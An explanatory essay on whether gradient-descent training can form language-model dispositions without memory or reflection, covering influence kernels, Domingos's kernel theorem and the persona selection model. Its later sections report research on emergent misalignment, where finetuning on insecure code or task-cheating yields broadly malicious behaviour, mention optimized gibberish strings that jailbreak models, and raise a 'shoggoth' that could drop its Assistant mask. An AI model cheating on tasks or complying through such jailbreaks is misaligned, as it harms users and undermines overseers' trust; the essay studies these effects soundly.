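# Can training take the place of memory and reflection in forming a language model's dispositions?

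## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, yet it often responds in a characteristic way across very different situations. People acquire such tendencies, or dispositions, partly by remembering what happened to them and reflecting on it. A doctor who once sent home a patient with a heart attack remembers the case, works out what went wrong, and is careful about chest pain from then on. Researchers disagree about whether training, the process that builds a language model, can produce similar dispositions without memory or reflection.

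Caution is a good test case. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models from six companies three tasks: steering a drone through wind the model could not observe, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and dividing money among assets of low, medium and high volatility. They reset each model's memory between trials, so it could not carry anything from a medical trial into a financial one. In every trial the model both acted and rated the danger from 0 to 100. Sun and colleagues then fitted a curve from the danger rating to the boldness of the action, which distinguishes a model that rates the danger low from one that rates it high and acts boldly anyway. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and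 the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others is only 0.33, which could easily arise by chance with six models.

Newer models show more of this consistency. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between an even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and looked for the guaranteed amount at which each model switched. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6, which is cautious, and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which they treat as neutral. The newer models also changed their choices less when the payoffs or the setting changed. Mikaelson and colleagues think this is because these models more often calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. Applying this one calculation everywhere would look much like having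 a general attitude to risk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went against the trend, as it was more cautious and varied more between domains.

### How a model gets its weights

A language model is a neural network, a large number of simple calculating units joined in layers. Every connection between units has a strength, and that strength is a number, the weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as the adjustment of these weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The weights typically start out random, and training repeats one loop:

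1. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next.
2. The training program compares those probabilities with the word that did come next and computes the loss, a number that is high when the prediction was bad.
3. The program works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step that way. This is gradient descent.
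4. The loop starts again with other text.

In *How a model got its weights*, Trott uses the phrase "I like my coffee with cream and", where the next word is "sugar". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "sugar". A model that gave it 50% has a loss of about 0.7, and a model that gave it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. In practice, the program averages the loss over thousands of examples before it adjusts the weights, so no single sentence determines how they change.

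In pretraining, a model learns to predict ordinary text in this way, including books, web pages and computer code. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) stresses that the objective is the same whether the text is a question, an answer or a remark about consciousness. In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant by training it on example answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which a score for the model's own answer replaces the known next word. Both stages normally change the same weights.

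Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The context, which is the text the model processes while it answers, varies from one conversation to the next. It includes the user's question, any documents, and the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens the context to working memory and distinguishes it from the text used in training. A model can learn a new task from a few examples in its context, and *Learning without training* (2025) points out that its weights do not change when this happens. The context affects the weights only if developers later train on that text.

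Information in a model's weights is not interchangeable with information in its context. According to *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025), a model with new information in its context can often draw logical inferences that it does not draw after standard training on the same kind of information. This is a reason for caution about the claim that training can stand in for memory.

### What counts as memory and what counts as reflection

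The word "memory" covers three things in this debate, and much of the confusion comes from sliding between them.

- **Recall** brings a particular past episode to bear on a present answer. The doctor's memory of the patient sent home is recall. A model without added equipment has no record of earlier conversations, so it cannot do this with them.
- **Information in the weights** is what training leaves behind. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for general readers, uses the name "parametric memory" for it. Some of this information is quite specific. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per weight about the particular data they trained on. Even so, a model that reproduces a training passage word for word need not be recalling an episode, since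 the passage can come out with no trace of when or where it went in.
- **Notes supplied at run time** are text that software saves from one conversation and inserts at the start of another. A user states a preference on Tuesday, the assistant writes it down, and on Thursday the note is in the context before the user types anything. The weights are the same on both days.

Saying that a model has tendencies "without memory" therefore means that it has them without recall. Nobody in the debate denies that the weights hold an enormous amount of information. It is less clear whether notes count as recall. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that an external log is not yet autobiographical memory, because the system may merely retrieve a past event as more text, with no lasting change in how it evaluates things.

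Reflection is examining one's own judgments and revising them for reasons. A model can do something like this while it answers. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* gives "better double-check that logic before answering" as an example of thinking about one's own thinking, and many current models write such sentences in their intermediate steps. This happens in the context and doesn't change the weights.

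Unlike reflection, gradient descent computes a direction that lowers the loss and moves the weights along it, without evaluating whether a judgment was good. In reinforcement learning, however, the model first writes an answer, which may include self-criticism, and the update then makes that kind of writing more or less likely. Reflection can therefore be part of what a model trains on, although the update itself is still arithmetic.

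### Dispositions and what may lie beneath them

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, including conditions that have never come up. Sugar is soluble even while it is dry. A model is cautious about medicines only if it would also urge care with a drug released after its training, or with a fictional one. Without the part about untried conditions, the word would fit any list of past responses, and a lookup table would have dispositions too. For language models, this is the most important part of the definition, because almost every conversation of any length is a string of words that no training text contained.

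It is also the hardest part to establish. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit "plus" and "quus" equally well. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the puzzle to language models and concludes that a disposition formed on one range of cases is not guaranteed to extend correctly beyond it. The puzzle applies to people as much as to models. The narrower, practical lesson is that finding out whether a model has a disposition requires testing it well away from the cases that formed it.

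If a model passes such tests, a further question is what explains the pattern. One possible explanation is an underlying state, a single thing in the system that causes many different responses and so explains why they go together. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for such a state by showing models a patient's data and asking about chronic kidney disease in 16 different ways, including how probable it was, whether to order a test, and whether to accept a bet at certain odds. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, in this task and two unrelated ones, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. One state driving all the answers would produce this result, but an observer computes the number from the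 model's outputs, and it does not by itself locate a single cause inside the network.

A shallow regularity, by contrast, is a learned link between kinds of input and kinds of output that holds only for similar inputs. People distinguish properties that things have because of what they are from properties that those things merely tend to have. For example, being a dog explains why a dog has four legs, but being a barn doesn't explain why a barn is red. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026), most language models seemed to draw this distinction but were tracking how common the property was, and they failed when commonness was held constant. GPT-4 still succeeded, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

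Reading a model's answers often won't show which of these is at work, because surface regularities and deeper abstractions can both generate plausible text (*LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, 2026). Experiments can show more by changing one thing and measuring what else changes. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues trained models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who believes they are incapable. A model that had learned only the wording should not shift in any particular direction on other kinds of question. One that had learned a gloomy tone should shift towards all negative beliefs alike, and one that had acquired the belief should shift most towards that belief. Wu and colleagues tested six beliefs in ten models, and for five of the six the largest shift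 was towards the trained belief.

### The argument and where it is open to dispute

The case for training as a substitute for memory and reflection comes down to five premises.

1. All training contexts adjust one shared set of weights.
2. The adjustments from many contexts add up.
3. What many contexts have in common survives the adding, and what is peculiar to one context mostly cancels.
4. The resulting weights govern how the model responds in new contexts.
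5. None of these steps requires the model to recall an episode or to reflect on its judgments.

If all five hold, training can form dispositions without recall or reflection. In the case of caution, training text contains many passages in which a careful person checks before doing something irreversible. The drugs, sums of money and names differ between passages but the checking recurs, so on this account the weights retain the checking rather than the details.

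Premises 1 and 2 describe how gradient descent ordinarily works and are not in dispute. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) note in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* that training examples interact only in the weight update, so the network must find anything they have in common there. Each step starts from weights that earlier steps have changed, so adding the updates is not quite like summing a list of fixed numbers.

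The problems start with premise 3, that what examples have in common survives training while what is peculiar to each cancels. The idea comes from Chatterjee's *Coherent Gradients* (2020), which proposed that similar examples push the weights in similar directions and so reinforce each other. In support, *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which suppressing weakly supported pushes sharply narrowed the gap between performance on training data and on new data, even when many labels were wrong. But "cancels" overstates the theory, because peculiar pushes may stay weak only because they don't add up. Where examples share nothing, Chatterjee and Zielinski expect the network to fit them case by case, and Morris and colleagues found that models memorize particular data until their capacity is full. *Towards understanding deep learning with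 the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that the theory holds only at the very beginning of training, after which a small set of difficult examples strongly influences each update.

What survives may also be trivial. The most obvious similarity between texts is how often each word occurs. Trott describes experiments in which small models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then counts of word pairs, then counts of longer sequences, before going beyond what such counts can capture.

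This is relevant to premise 4. The model's fixed weights and the context together govern how it responds in a new context. The dispute is over whether the weights do so through a few broad tendencies or a very large number of narrow ones.

Premise 5 is easy to defend as a description of the update but harder to defend as an account of where the tendencies come from. The people who wrote the training text did remember and reflect, so a critic can reply that training relies on the products of memory and reflection rather than taking their place.

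Four views differ on these premises. The pooling view accepts all five and holds that training does for a model much of what accumulated experience does for a person. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then show up everywhere. The shallow-regularity view is that training forms only many local links, which look like a general disposition as long as the test resembles the training text. The fourth view is that training shapes dispositions but leaves out something that only memory and reflection can supply. Zare argues that character needs a history that the agent carries forward as its own, and *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* predicts that models with lasting memory will accumulate new beliefs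 and behaviours after training ends.

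## The case that training does the work of memory

The pooling view compares training to a person's accumulated experience, but it doesn't need that comparison. For a model that learns by gradient descent, one can calculate how much training on one example changes the model's answer to another, then add up these effects over all of training.

### How one update changes other answers

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied this calculation to language models. Suppose a model trains on a context *x* and the word *y* that came next in it. How does this change the probabilities of the possible next words in some other context *x′*? The derivation has three steps:

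1. The update is small, so the change in the log-probabilities at *x′* is roughly their gradient (how fast they change as each weight changes) times the change in the weights.
2. Gradient descent fixes the change in the weights. It is minus the learning rate η, a small number that sets the size of the step, times the gradient of the loss at *x*.
3. Both gradients pass through the logits, which are the raw scores that the network computes for every word before converting them into probabilities. The chain rule of calculus splits each gradient at that point.

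Collecting the pieces gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \;\approx\; -\eta \, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y)$$

where π stands for the model's probabilities. The error is of order η², so it is negligible for a single small step.

**G is the gap** between the prediction at *x* and the word that came next. It is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for that word. A text the model already predicts well has a small gap, so training on it changes the model's predictions little on any text.

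**K, the influence kernel,** multiplies the gradients of the logits at *x′* and *x* weight by weight and adds up the products. It is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, and zero when the two contexts depend on separate weights. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, interprets K as a measure of similarity that is specific to the model. Two texts can look alike to a reader and have a small K, or look different and have a large one.

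**A keeps the probabilities at *x′* adding up to one.** It subtracts the average push, weighted by the current probabilities, from the push on each word. A push of 1 on one word alone therefore raises that word's log-probability by only 0.01 if the model already gives it 99% probability, but by 0.9 if the model gives it 10%.

In this example with invented numbers, the model trains on "Before wiping the disk, she checked", and the other context is "Before giving the injection, he". Only three words can come next, the learning rate is 0.1, and K transfers half of the push on each word to the same word in the other context.

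| | "checked" | "shrugged" | "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after "wiping the disk, she" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gap G | −0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Probability after "giving the injection, he", before the update | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Change in log-probability there | +0.0425 | −0.0225 | −0.0125 |
| Probability there after the update | 0.313 | 0.391 | 0.296 |

Training on one sentence about a disk has made the model slightly more likely to check before an injection. If K were zero, that likelihood would not have changed.

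In real text, every word of an answer depends on the words before it, which complicates the calculation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on why models refuse harmless requests, therefore applies the formula only to the first token (word or word fragment) of the answer.

The influence described by the formula can be harmful. Ren trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and looked at how a single update on a "4" changed its predictions for other images. The update barely affected the prediction for a "0", but for a "9", which looks more like a "4", it raised the probability of the wrong label, "4". Ren and Sutherland suggest that something similar may explain why language models sometimes answer one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another.

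Influence from similar examples can also correct a bad one, at least for a while. In another of Ren's experiments, a small network learned to sort artificial data into three classes, and some examples had labels that didn't fit them, as if a picture of a horse were labelled "plane". The network's prediction for such an example first moved towards the class that did fit, and only later towards the label. Ren attributes this to the influence of similar examples, most of which had fitting labels. Once the network predicts those examples well, their influence shrinks, and the network memorizes the example's own label.

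These effects can add up over many updates only if K doesn't change erratically. Ren found that for most of training, the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable, even while the size of K changed a lot. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland confirmed a similar stability in finetuning, the further training of pretrained language models.

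The same calculation works for reinforcement learning, with each example's contribution multiplied by its reward. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, splits K into two parts. One measures how similar the network's internal features are in the two contexts, and the other depends on how those features change with the weights. The features were quite similar even for unrelated samples, with an average cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When these similarities are never negative, rewarding a word pushes up that word more than any other, whatever the context, through the feature part of K. Tomihari uses this to explain why models become more confident and less varied after reinforcement learning. It is also a problem for the pooling view, because influence that spreads to every context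 alike can't produce caution specifically about irreversible actions. That caution requires K to be large between some contexts and small between others.

### A thousand contexts and one shared weight

To see how the effects of many examples add up, consider a model simple enough to solve by hand. There are 1,000 contexts, and the model's prediction in context *i* is

$$f_i = w_0 + w_i$$

The shared weight $w_0$ applies to a feature present in every context, such as "someone is about to do something irreversible". The private weight $w_i$ applies to a feature present only in context *i*, such as the disk or the injection. The target, which could represent a degree of caution, is 0.5 in every context. All weights start at zero, the loss is half the squared error summed over the contexts, and the learning rate is 0.001.

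Before the first step, the model predicts 0 in every context, so each prediction is 0.5 too low. All 1,000 errors contribute to the shared weight's update, so it moves by 0.001 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 0.5. Only one error contributes to each private weight's update, so each moves by 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005.

After one step, the model already responds correctly to a context it has never trained on. The private weight for that context is still zero, but the shared feature is present, so the model predicts 0.5. In the contexts it did train on, it predicts 0.5005, which is slightly too high. The second step corrects nearly all of this error, and the shared weight settles at about 0.4995, with each private weight at about 0.0005.

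The influence kernel gives the same result. Any two different contexts share one weight, so the kernel K between them is 1. Training on a single context would move the prediction for a new context by only 0.0005, and it takes all 1,000 to move it by 0.5.

The number of contexts matters a great deal. At every step, the shared weight moves by the sum of what the private weights move by, so with *n* contexts it ends at 0.5 × *n*/(*n* + 1):

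| Number of training contexts | Final shared weight, which is also the prediction for a new context |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.4545 |
| 100 | 0.4950 |
| 1,000 | 0.4995 |

With one context, nothing distinguishes the general feature from the peculiar one, so the model splits the response equally between them. With 1,000 contexts, nearly all of the response goes to the shared feature, and removing one context would change the shared weight by about 0.0000005. In this sense, the tendency depends on the whole set of contexts rather than on any single episode.

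Chatterjee and Zielinski use a smaller model of this kind to explain why networks that could memorize their training data often generalize instead. They train it on four examples, each with its own feature. In one dataset, the examples also share a feature, and the average gradient on its weight is four times as large as on the weight of any example's own feature. The other dataset has no informative common feature. Gradient descent fits the training examples perfectly in both cases. On an unseen fifth example, the model gets 80% of the way to the right answer with the common feature and stays at zero without it.

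They also consider replacing the average push on each weight with the median. Most examples don't push on any given private weight, so the median there is zero and the model would learn only the common feature. Ordinary gradient descent uses the average, so a little of each private detail stays in the weights.

The thousand-context model shows that pooling without recall is possible, but it doesn't show that language models do it, because the example is simplified in several ways. The shared feature is given as a separate input, whereas a language model has to form anything like "irreversible" from words. The targets also all agree. If they differed, the shared weight would end up at a compromise value, and the private weights would account for some of the remaining differences. Finally, the example has no patterns of intermediate generality, such as one for medical contexts only, that could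 compete with the shared feature.

### Domingos's theorem

For networks with many layers, nobody can read the outcome off a few weights in this way, but a general result covers them too. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos proved that the trained model's output is a sum of contributions from the training examples.

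A kernel machine is an older and simpler kind of learning program. It stores training examples, measures how similar a new input is to each of them, and outputs a weighted sum. The function that measures the similarity is the kernel. In Domingos's theorem, the output of the trained model for an input *x* is

$$f(x) = b(x) + \sum_i a_i(x)\, K_{\text{path}}(x, x_i)$$

Here *b* is the model before training, the sum runs over all training examples $x_i$, and $a_i$ reflects how strongly the loss on example *i* pushed on its output during training. The path kernel is

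$$K_{\text{path}}(x, x') = \int \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x')\, dt$$

This is the influence kernel summed over the path the weights take during training. The proof follows from the one-step calculation. At each moment, every training example changes the output at *x* by an amount that depends on its loss and on K at that moment. The sum of these changes over training is the difference between the trained model's output at *x* and the initial model's.

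The theorem is exact only for infinitely small steps. As Domingos notes, its formula also differs from an ordinary kernel machine because the coefficients $a_i$ depend on the new input *x* instead of being fixed. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and prefer an earlier form of the sum, with a kernel machine at each moment of training. They also extend the result to models with many outputs and to steps of finite size, with an error that grows with the squares of the step sizes. For linear models like the one with 1,000 contexts, this error is zero.

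Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the approximation for a large class of networks. The theorem assumes that the gradient adjusts continuously as the weights move, but a real update computes the gradient once and then moves the weights by a whole step. Bell and colleagues measured this difference and found that it introduced significant errors into the earlier versions. Their version follows the actual training steps. It represents the model as a collection of kernel machines, one for each step, and for classifiers with the usual cross-entropy loss these combine into a single one. But the exact result requires an initial model that gives the same output for every input. A pretrained language model's outputs vary with the input, so for finetuning most of the model's behaviour is contained in *b*, and the sum covers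 only what the finetuning added.

Developers train language models with optimizers such as Adam rather than plain gradient descent. These optimizers work on random batches of examples, carry over part of earlier updates and adjust the step size for each weight. Domingos had left these variants as an open problem. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) proves versions of the theorem for several of them, including Adam, at finite learning rates. The result applies to the model's output averaged over the random choice of batches, and it assumes smooth networks. The optimizer changes how much each example counts and which directions in weight space matter for similarity, but the output is still a sum over training examples.

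### How well the simple version fits real finetuning

The theorem lets the kernel change throughout training, which makes it general but hard to use for predictions. A stricter account keeps the kernel fixed at its initial value. The model's output then changes linearly with the weights, as it did with the 1,000 contexts, and one could predict the effect of finetuning from the pretrained model alone.

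Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this account on 14 language tasks. The fixed kernel often described the finetuning well when they presented the task as filling in a blank, for example by adding "It was ___" to a film review and comparing "great" with "terrible" as the missing word, but not when they put a new classifier on top of the model instead. They attribute this to pretraining, which had already taught the models to fill in blanks and so left finetuning little to change. The formula they derived for Adam covers only the early stage of training.

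Staying close to the pretrained weights should also help. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* by adding a penalty for moving away from those weights. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, on RoBERTa, a model with 125 million weights. On a test of grammatical judgment, a moderate penalty reduced the gap between the finetuned model and its linear approximation from 1.47 to 1.12, and accuracy barely changed (79.6%, against 79.7% without a penalty). A penalty five times as strong reduced the gap to 1.06, but accuracy fell to 74.6%.

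The results are less consistent on a second task, judging whether film reviews are positive. Strong penalties again reduced the gap, from 2.79 to as little as 1.71, but weak ones increased it to as much as 3.40. A stronger penalty therefore brings the model closer to linear over only part of the range of penalty strengths.

The linear account fits some finetuning of small models, mainly when the task resembles pretraining and the weights don't move far. These experiments didn't test it on pretraining, where a network starts from random weights and learns almost everything it knows, and they used models far smaller than today's chat assistants.

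### Integration, or similarity to stored examples?

Supporters of the pooling view can take Domingos's theorem as a precise statement of their position. Every training example contributes to every answer, by differing amounts, and the model doesn't have to look any of them up. Domingos points out that the time and space needed for an answer don't grow with the number of examples, because the weights hold them all in superposition (added together).

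Domingos draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Kernel machines memorize their data and compare new inputs with it, so if deep networks are kernel machines, they do the same. On this reading, the theorem casts doubt on the common belief that deep learning discovers new ways of representing the world. It would also explain why networks can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data.

The model with 1,000 contexts shows how both readings can fit the same facts. Its prediction for a new context, 0.4995, is both the value of a single weight, which stands for a general tendency, and the sum of contributions of 0.0004995 from each of 1,000 stored examples. Because these are two ways of writing the same number, no test of the model's predictions could favour one reading over the other.

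The readings lead to different predictions about inputs far from the training data. Courtois and colleagues trained a network to fill in a shape when given its outline. A simple rule solves the task: go along each row of the image and switch between "outside" and "inside" at every crossing of the outline. The network reached almost 100% accuracy on shapes like those in training but failed on more complicated ones, so it had not learned the rule. This is what one would expect if it were comparing new shapes with stored examples.

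The main reply to Domingos is that training also shapes the similarity measure, the kernel K. K depends on the gradients, which depend on the weights, and training changes the weights. Guo and colleagues tracked the kernel in small networks and found that inputs of the same class became more similar by its measure during training. Domingos himself notes that inputs that look far apart, such as the separate peaks of a wave, can be close by this measure. Suppose a model has come to process "wiping the disk" and "giving the injection" in much the same way because both are irreversible. Its caution could then be described as "mere similarity to stored examples" and still be a general disposition, since treating cases alike for what they have in common is a large part of having one.

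Domingos answers that the gradients that define similarity come from a function the network's designers chose in advance, and that training only selects among the features this function makes available. That is true, but it limits a large network only weakly, because the available features may include very abstract ones. The limit is tighter in nearly linear finetuning, where the similarity measure hardly changes. Caution learned from a few examples would then spread to whatever contexts the pretrained model already processes like those examples, and any generality would come from pretraining.

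Another experiment by Courtois and colleagues suggests that the theorem can't settle the matter. They reduced the shape-filling task to single rows of pixels and built a network whose structure suited the switching rule. With enough units per layer, the network learned the rule, and after training on rows with 10 crossings it handled rows with 20 almost without error. A slight change to the structure, such as enlarging one of its filters, stopped the network from finding the solution. The theorem applies whether or not a network learned the rule, and it would apply even to a network that memorized random labels. These networks differ in their kernels, particularly in how large the kernel is between contexts that share a principle but little else.

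## The case that training selects a character already learned from text

The same kind of person may respond in similar ways in contexts that share little wording or subject matter. Someone who double-checks a dose before an injection will probably also back up a disk before wiping it. Marks and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a model such regularities because they help it predict text. Suppose a man in a story secretly wants a job, and a former colleague who is applying for it asks him for a reference. To continue the story, a model has to represent what the man wants and believes. Marks and colleagues call such a simulated character a persona. Personas can be based on real people, fictional characters or the AI systems of science fiction.

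A pretrained model can already serve as a rough assistant if it continues a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". Marks and colleagues formally describe the pretrained model as having a probability distribution over personas, which includes hypotheses about whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example, made up of an input *x* and an output *y*, then acts as evidence about what sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*. In their account, the weight updates raise the probability of hypotheses that made *y* likely and lower the probability of those that made it unlikely.

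### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers and three hypotheses about the Assistant's character. A user asks for ordinary website code, and the training answer contains a security hole that the user didn't request. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance that such a character would write this answer, then divides each product by their sum, 0.027.

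| The Assistant is | Probability before | Chance of writing the flawed code | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 0.009 | 33% |
| careless | 8% | 10% | 0.008 | 30% |
| malicious | 2% | 50% | 0.010 | 37% |

Suppose a malicious character would answer a medical question harmfully 40% of the time, and the other two 0.1%. The training example then raises the overall chance of a harmful medical answer from 0.9% to 14.9%, although it had nothing to do with medicine.

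Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples of bad behaviour leads to broad bad behaviour, as training selecting a character the model had already learned from text. They apply the same reasoning to a model that learned to use archaic bird names, which were used mostly by people in the 19th century, and then answered other questions as if it were still that century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states.

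However, real training doesn't apply Bayes' rule, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that finetuning only updates the pretrained model's predictions in response to new evidence.

### Where the coherence would come from

In the model with 1,000 contexts, conflicting targets would have pushed the shared weight to a compromise value. With text, gradient descent favours keeping different kinds of people separate, because an author who is cautious in the first paragraph of a document is usually still cautious in the fourth. A model that infers what kind of person is writing therefore predicts both cautious surgeons and reckless gamblers better than one that averages them into a moderate caution that fits neither. As a result, the model's personas combine traits that go together in people.

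On this view, post-training only has to make one of the characters the model has already learned from text more likely and adjust its details, rather than assemble a coherent character from scattered examples. Marks and colleagues argue that this is also the easiest way for training to fit the data, because the data consists almost entirely of dialogues whose answers a helpful, knowledgeable person could have written.

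This greatly strengthens the critic's claim, in reply to premise 5, that training relies on the products of writers' memory and reflection, although Marks and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. A doctor who once sent home a patient with a heart attack may write careful notes for the next twenty years, and a model can learn carefulness from those notes even if none of them mentions that patient.

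Forgotten experiences also shape people's character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) gives the example of an adult who still avoids ledges because of a forgotten childhood fear of heights. The comparison with a model is limited, because the frightened child and the careful adult are the same person, whereas a model's caution comes from many strangers.

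Inheritance of character from text explains least about traits that few people have. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being turned off and with lacking persistent memory, neither of which appears often in fiction. They suggest writing stories about AI systems with such traits and adding the stories to the training data. The coherence of those traits would then come from writers who imagined such a character without having lived as one.

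### Inoculation prompting as a test

If training works through an inference about character, then training on the same output should have different effects depending on what the user asked for. In the example above, suppose the user requests insecure code. An honest or careless Assistant might write it 80% of the time and a malicious one 90%. Training on that code then raises the probability of malice only from 2% to 2.2%, and the chance of a harmful medical answer only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

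Changing the training prompt in this way is called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once that instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

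They then tried the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced broad misbehaviour on all three, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For the insecure code, a prompt describing the code's subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that left out the errors did not.

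These results fit the character account, but Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't need characters. They suggest that the prompt makes the training answer less surprising, which shrinks the gap G in the one-step formula and puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. The two explanations are hard to separate because they usually predict the same thing. In the invented example, the request lowers the loss on the flawed code from about 3.6 to 0.2, so a smaller shift between characters goes with a smaller surprise.

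Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a theory of the effect in a toy setting. Neutral training would have made a model's answers playful and brief. When prompts asked for brevity during training, the model still learned almost all of the playfulness but very little of the brevity. How strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted how much of it the model would learn, and this prediction again made no reference to characters.

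In another experiment, Tan and colleagues found that a model's expectations about a named character can limit how far a trained behavior spreads. They first trained a small model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers. Telling the model "You are Bob" during this later training limited the spread of Spanish about as well as directly instructing it to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

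The evidence from prompts given after training is less favourable. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could still bring out broad misbehaviour in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues also found, with several datasets, that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt set off misbehaviour even when they were innocent or had the opposite meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the prompts for unsafe training examples contained an invented word, and negating such a prompt often failed to stop the misbehaviour.

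If a model inferred a character from the meaning of "You write secure code", that character should be conscientious. Marks and colleagues can reply that they never claimed the Assistant is the same persona in every context, and that these prompts select a different one. But then superficial resemblance to a training prompt partly determines which character appears, as the shallow-regularity view predicts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that resemblance in the model's internal state predicts the return of a behaviour better than resemblance in wording does, so the triggers don't depend only on shared words.

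### Behaviour that seems to fit no character

Marks and colleagues themselves discuss what they call complicating evidence, in which models behave as few people or fictional characters do. Some models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered no, then retracted the answer. Researchers have also used optimization to find near-gibberish strings that get models to comply with harmful requests.

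Their explanation is that the model is simulating the Assistant badly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know the real boiling point. In the arithmetic case, the model may represent the Assistant both as someone who says "no" to suspiciously easy questions and as someone who knows the answer. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, because one can always attribute odd behaviour to bad simulation. They allow one exception, for text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, as when a novelist hides coded messages in the numbers a character mentions.

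Other work suggests that training does more than select a character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful finetuning also damages a model's ability to simulate characters and keep them distinct. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that finetuning on relevant documents by human authors did not reliably cause broad misbehaviour, but finetuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same content did. Supporters of the character account could say that only the answers are evidence about the Assistant, since other people wrote the documents. Vetter and colleagues attribute the difference to the format of the answers or to phrasing typical of models.

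### Is there any agency outside the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits fully explain what an AI assistant does. At one end of the range of possibilities they describe, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature, often called a shoggoth, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

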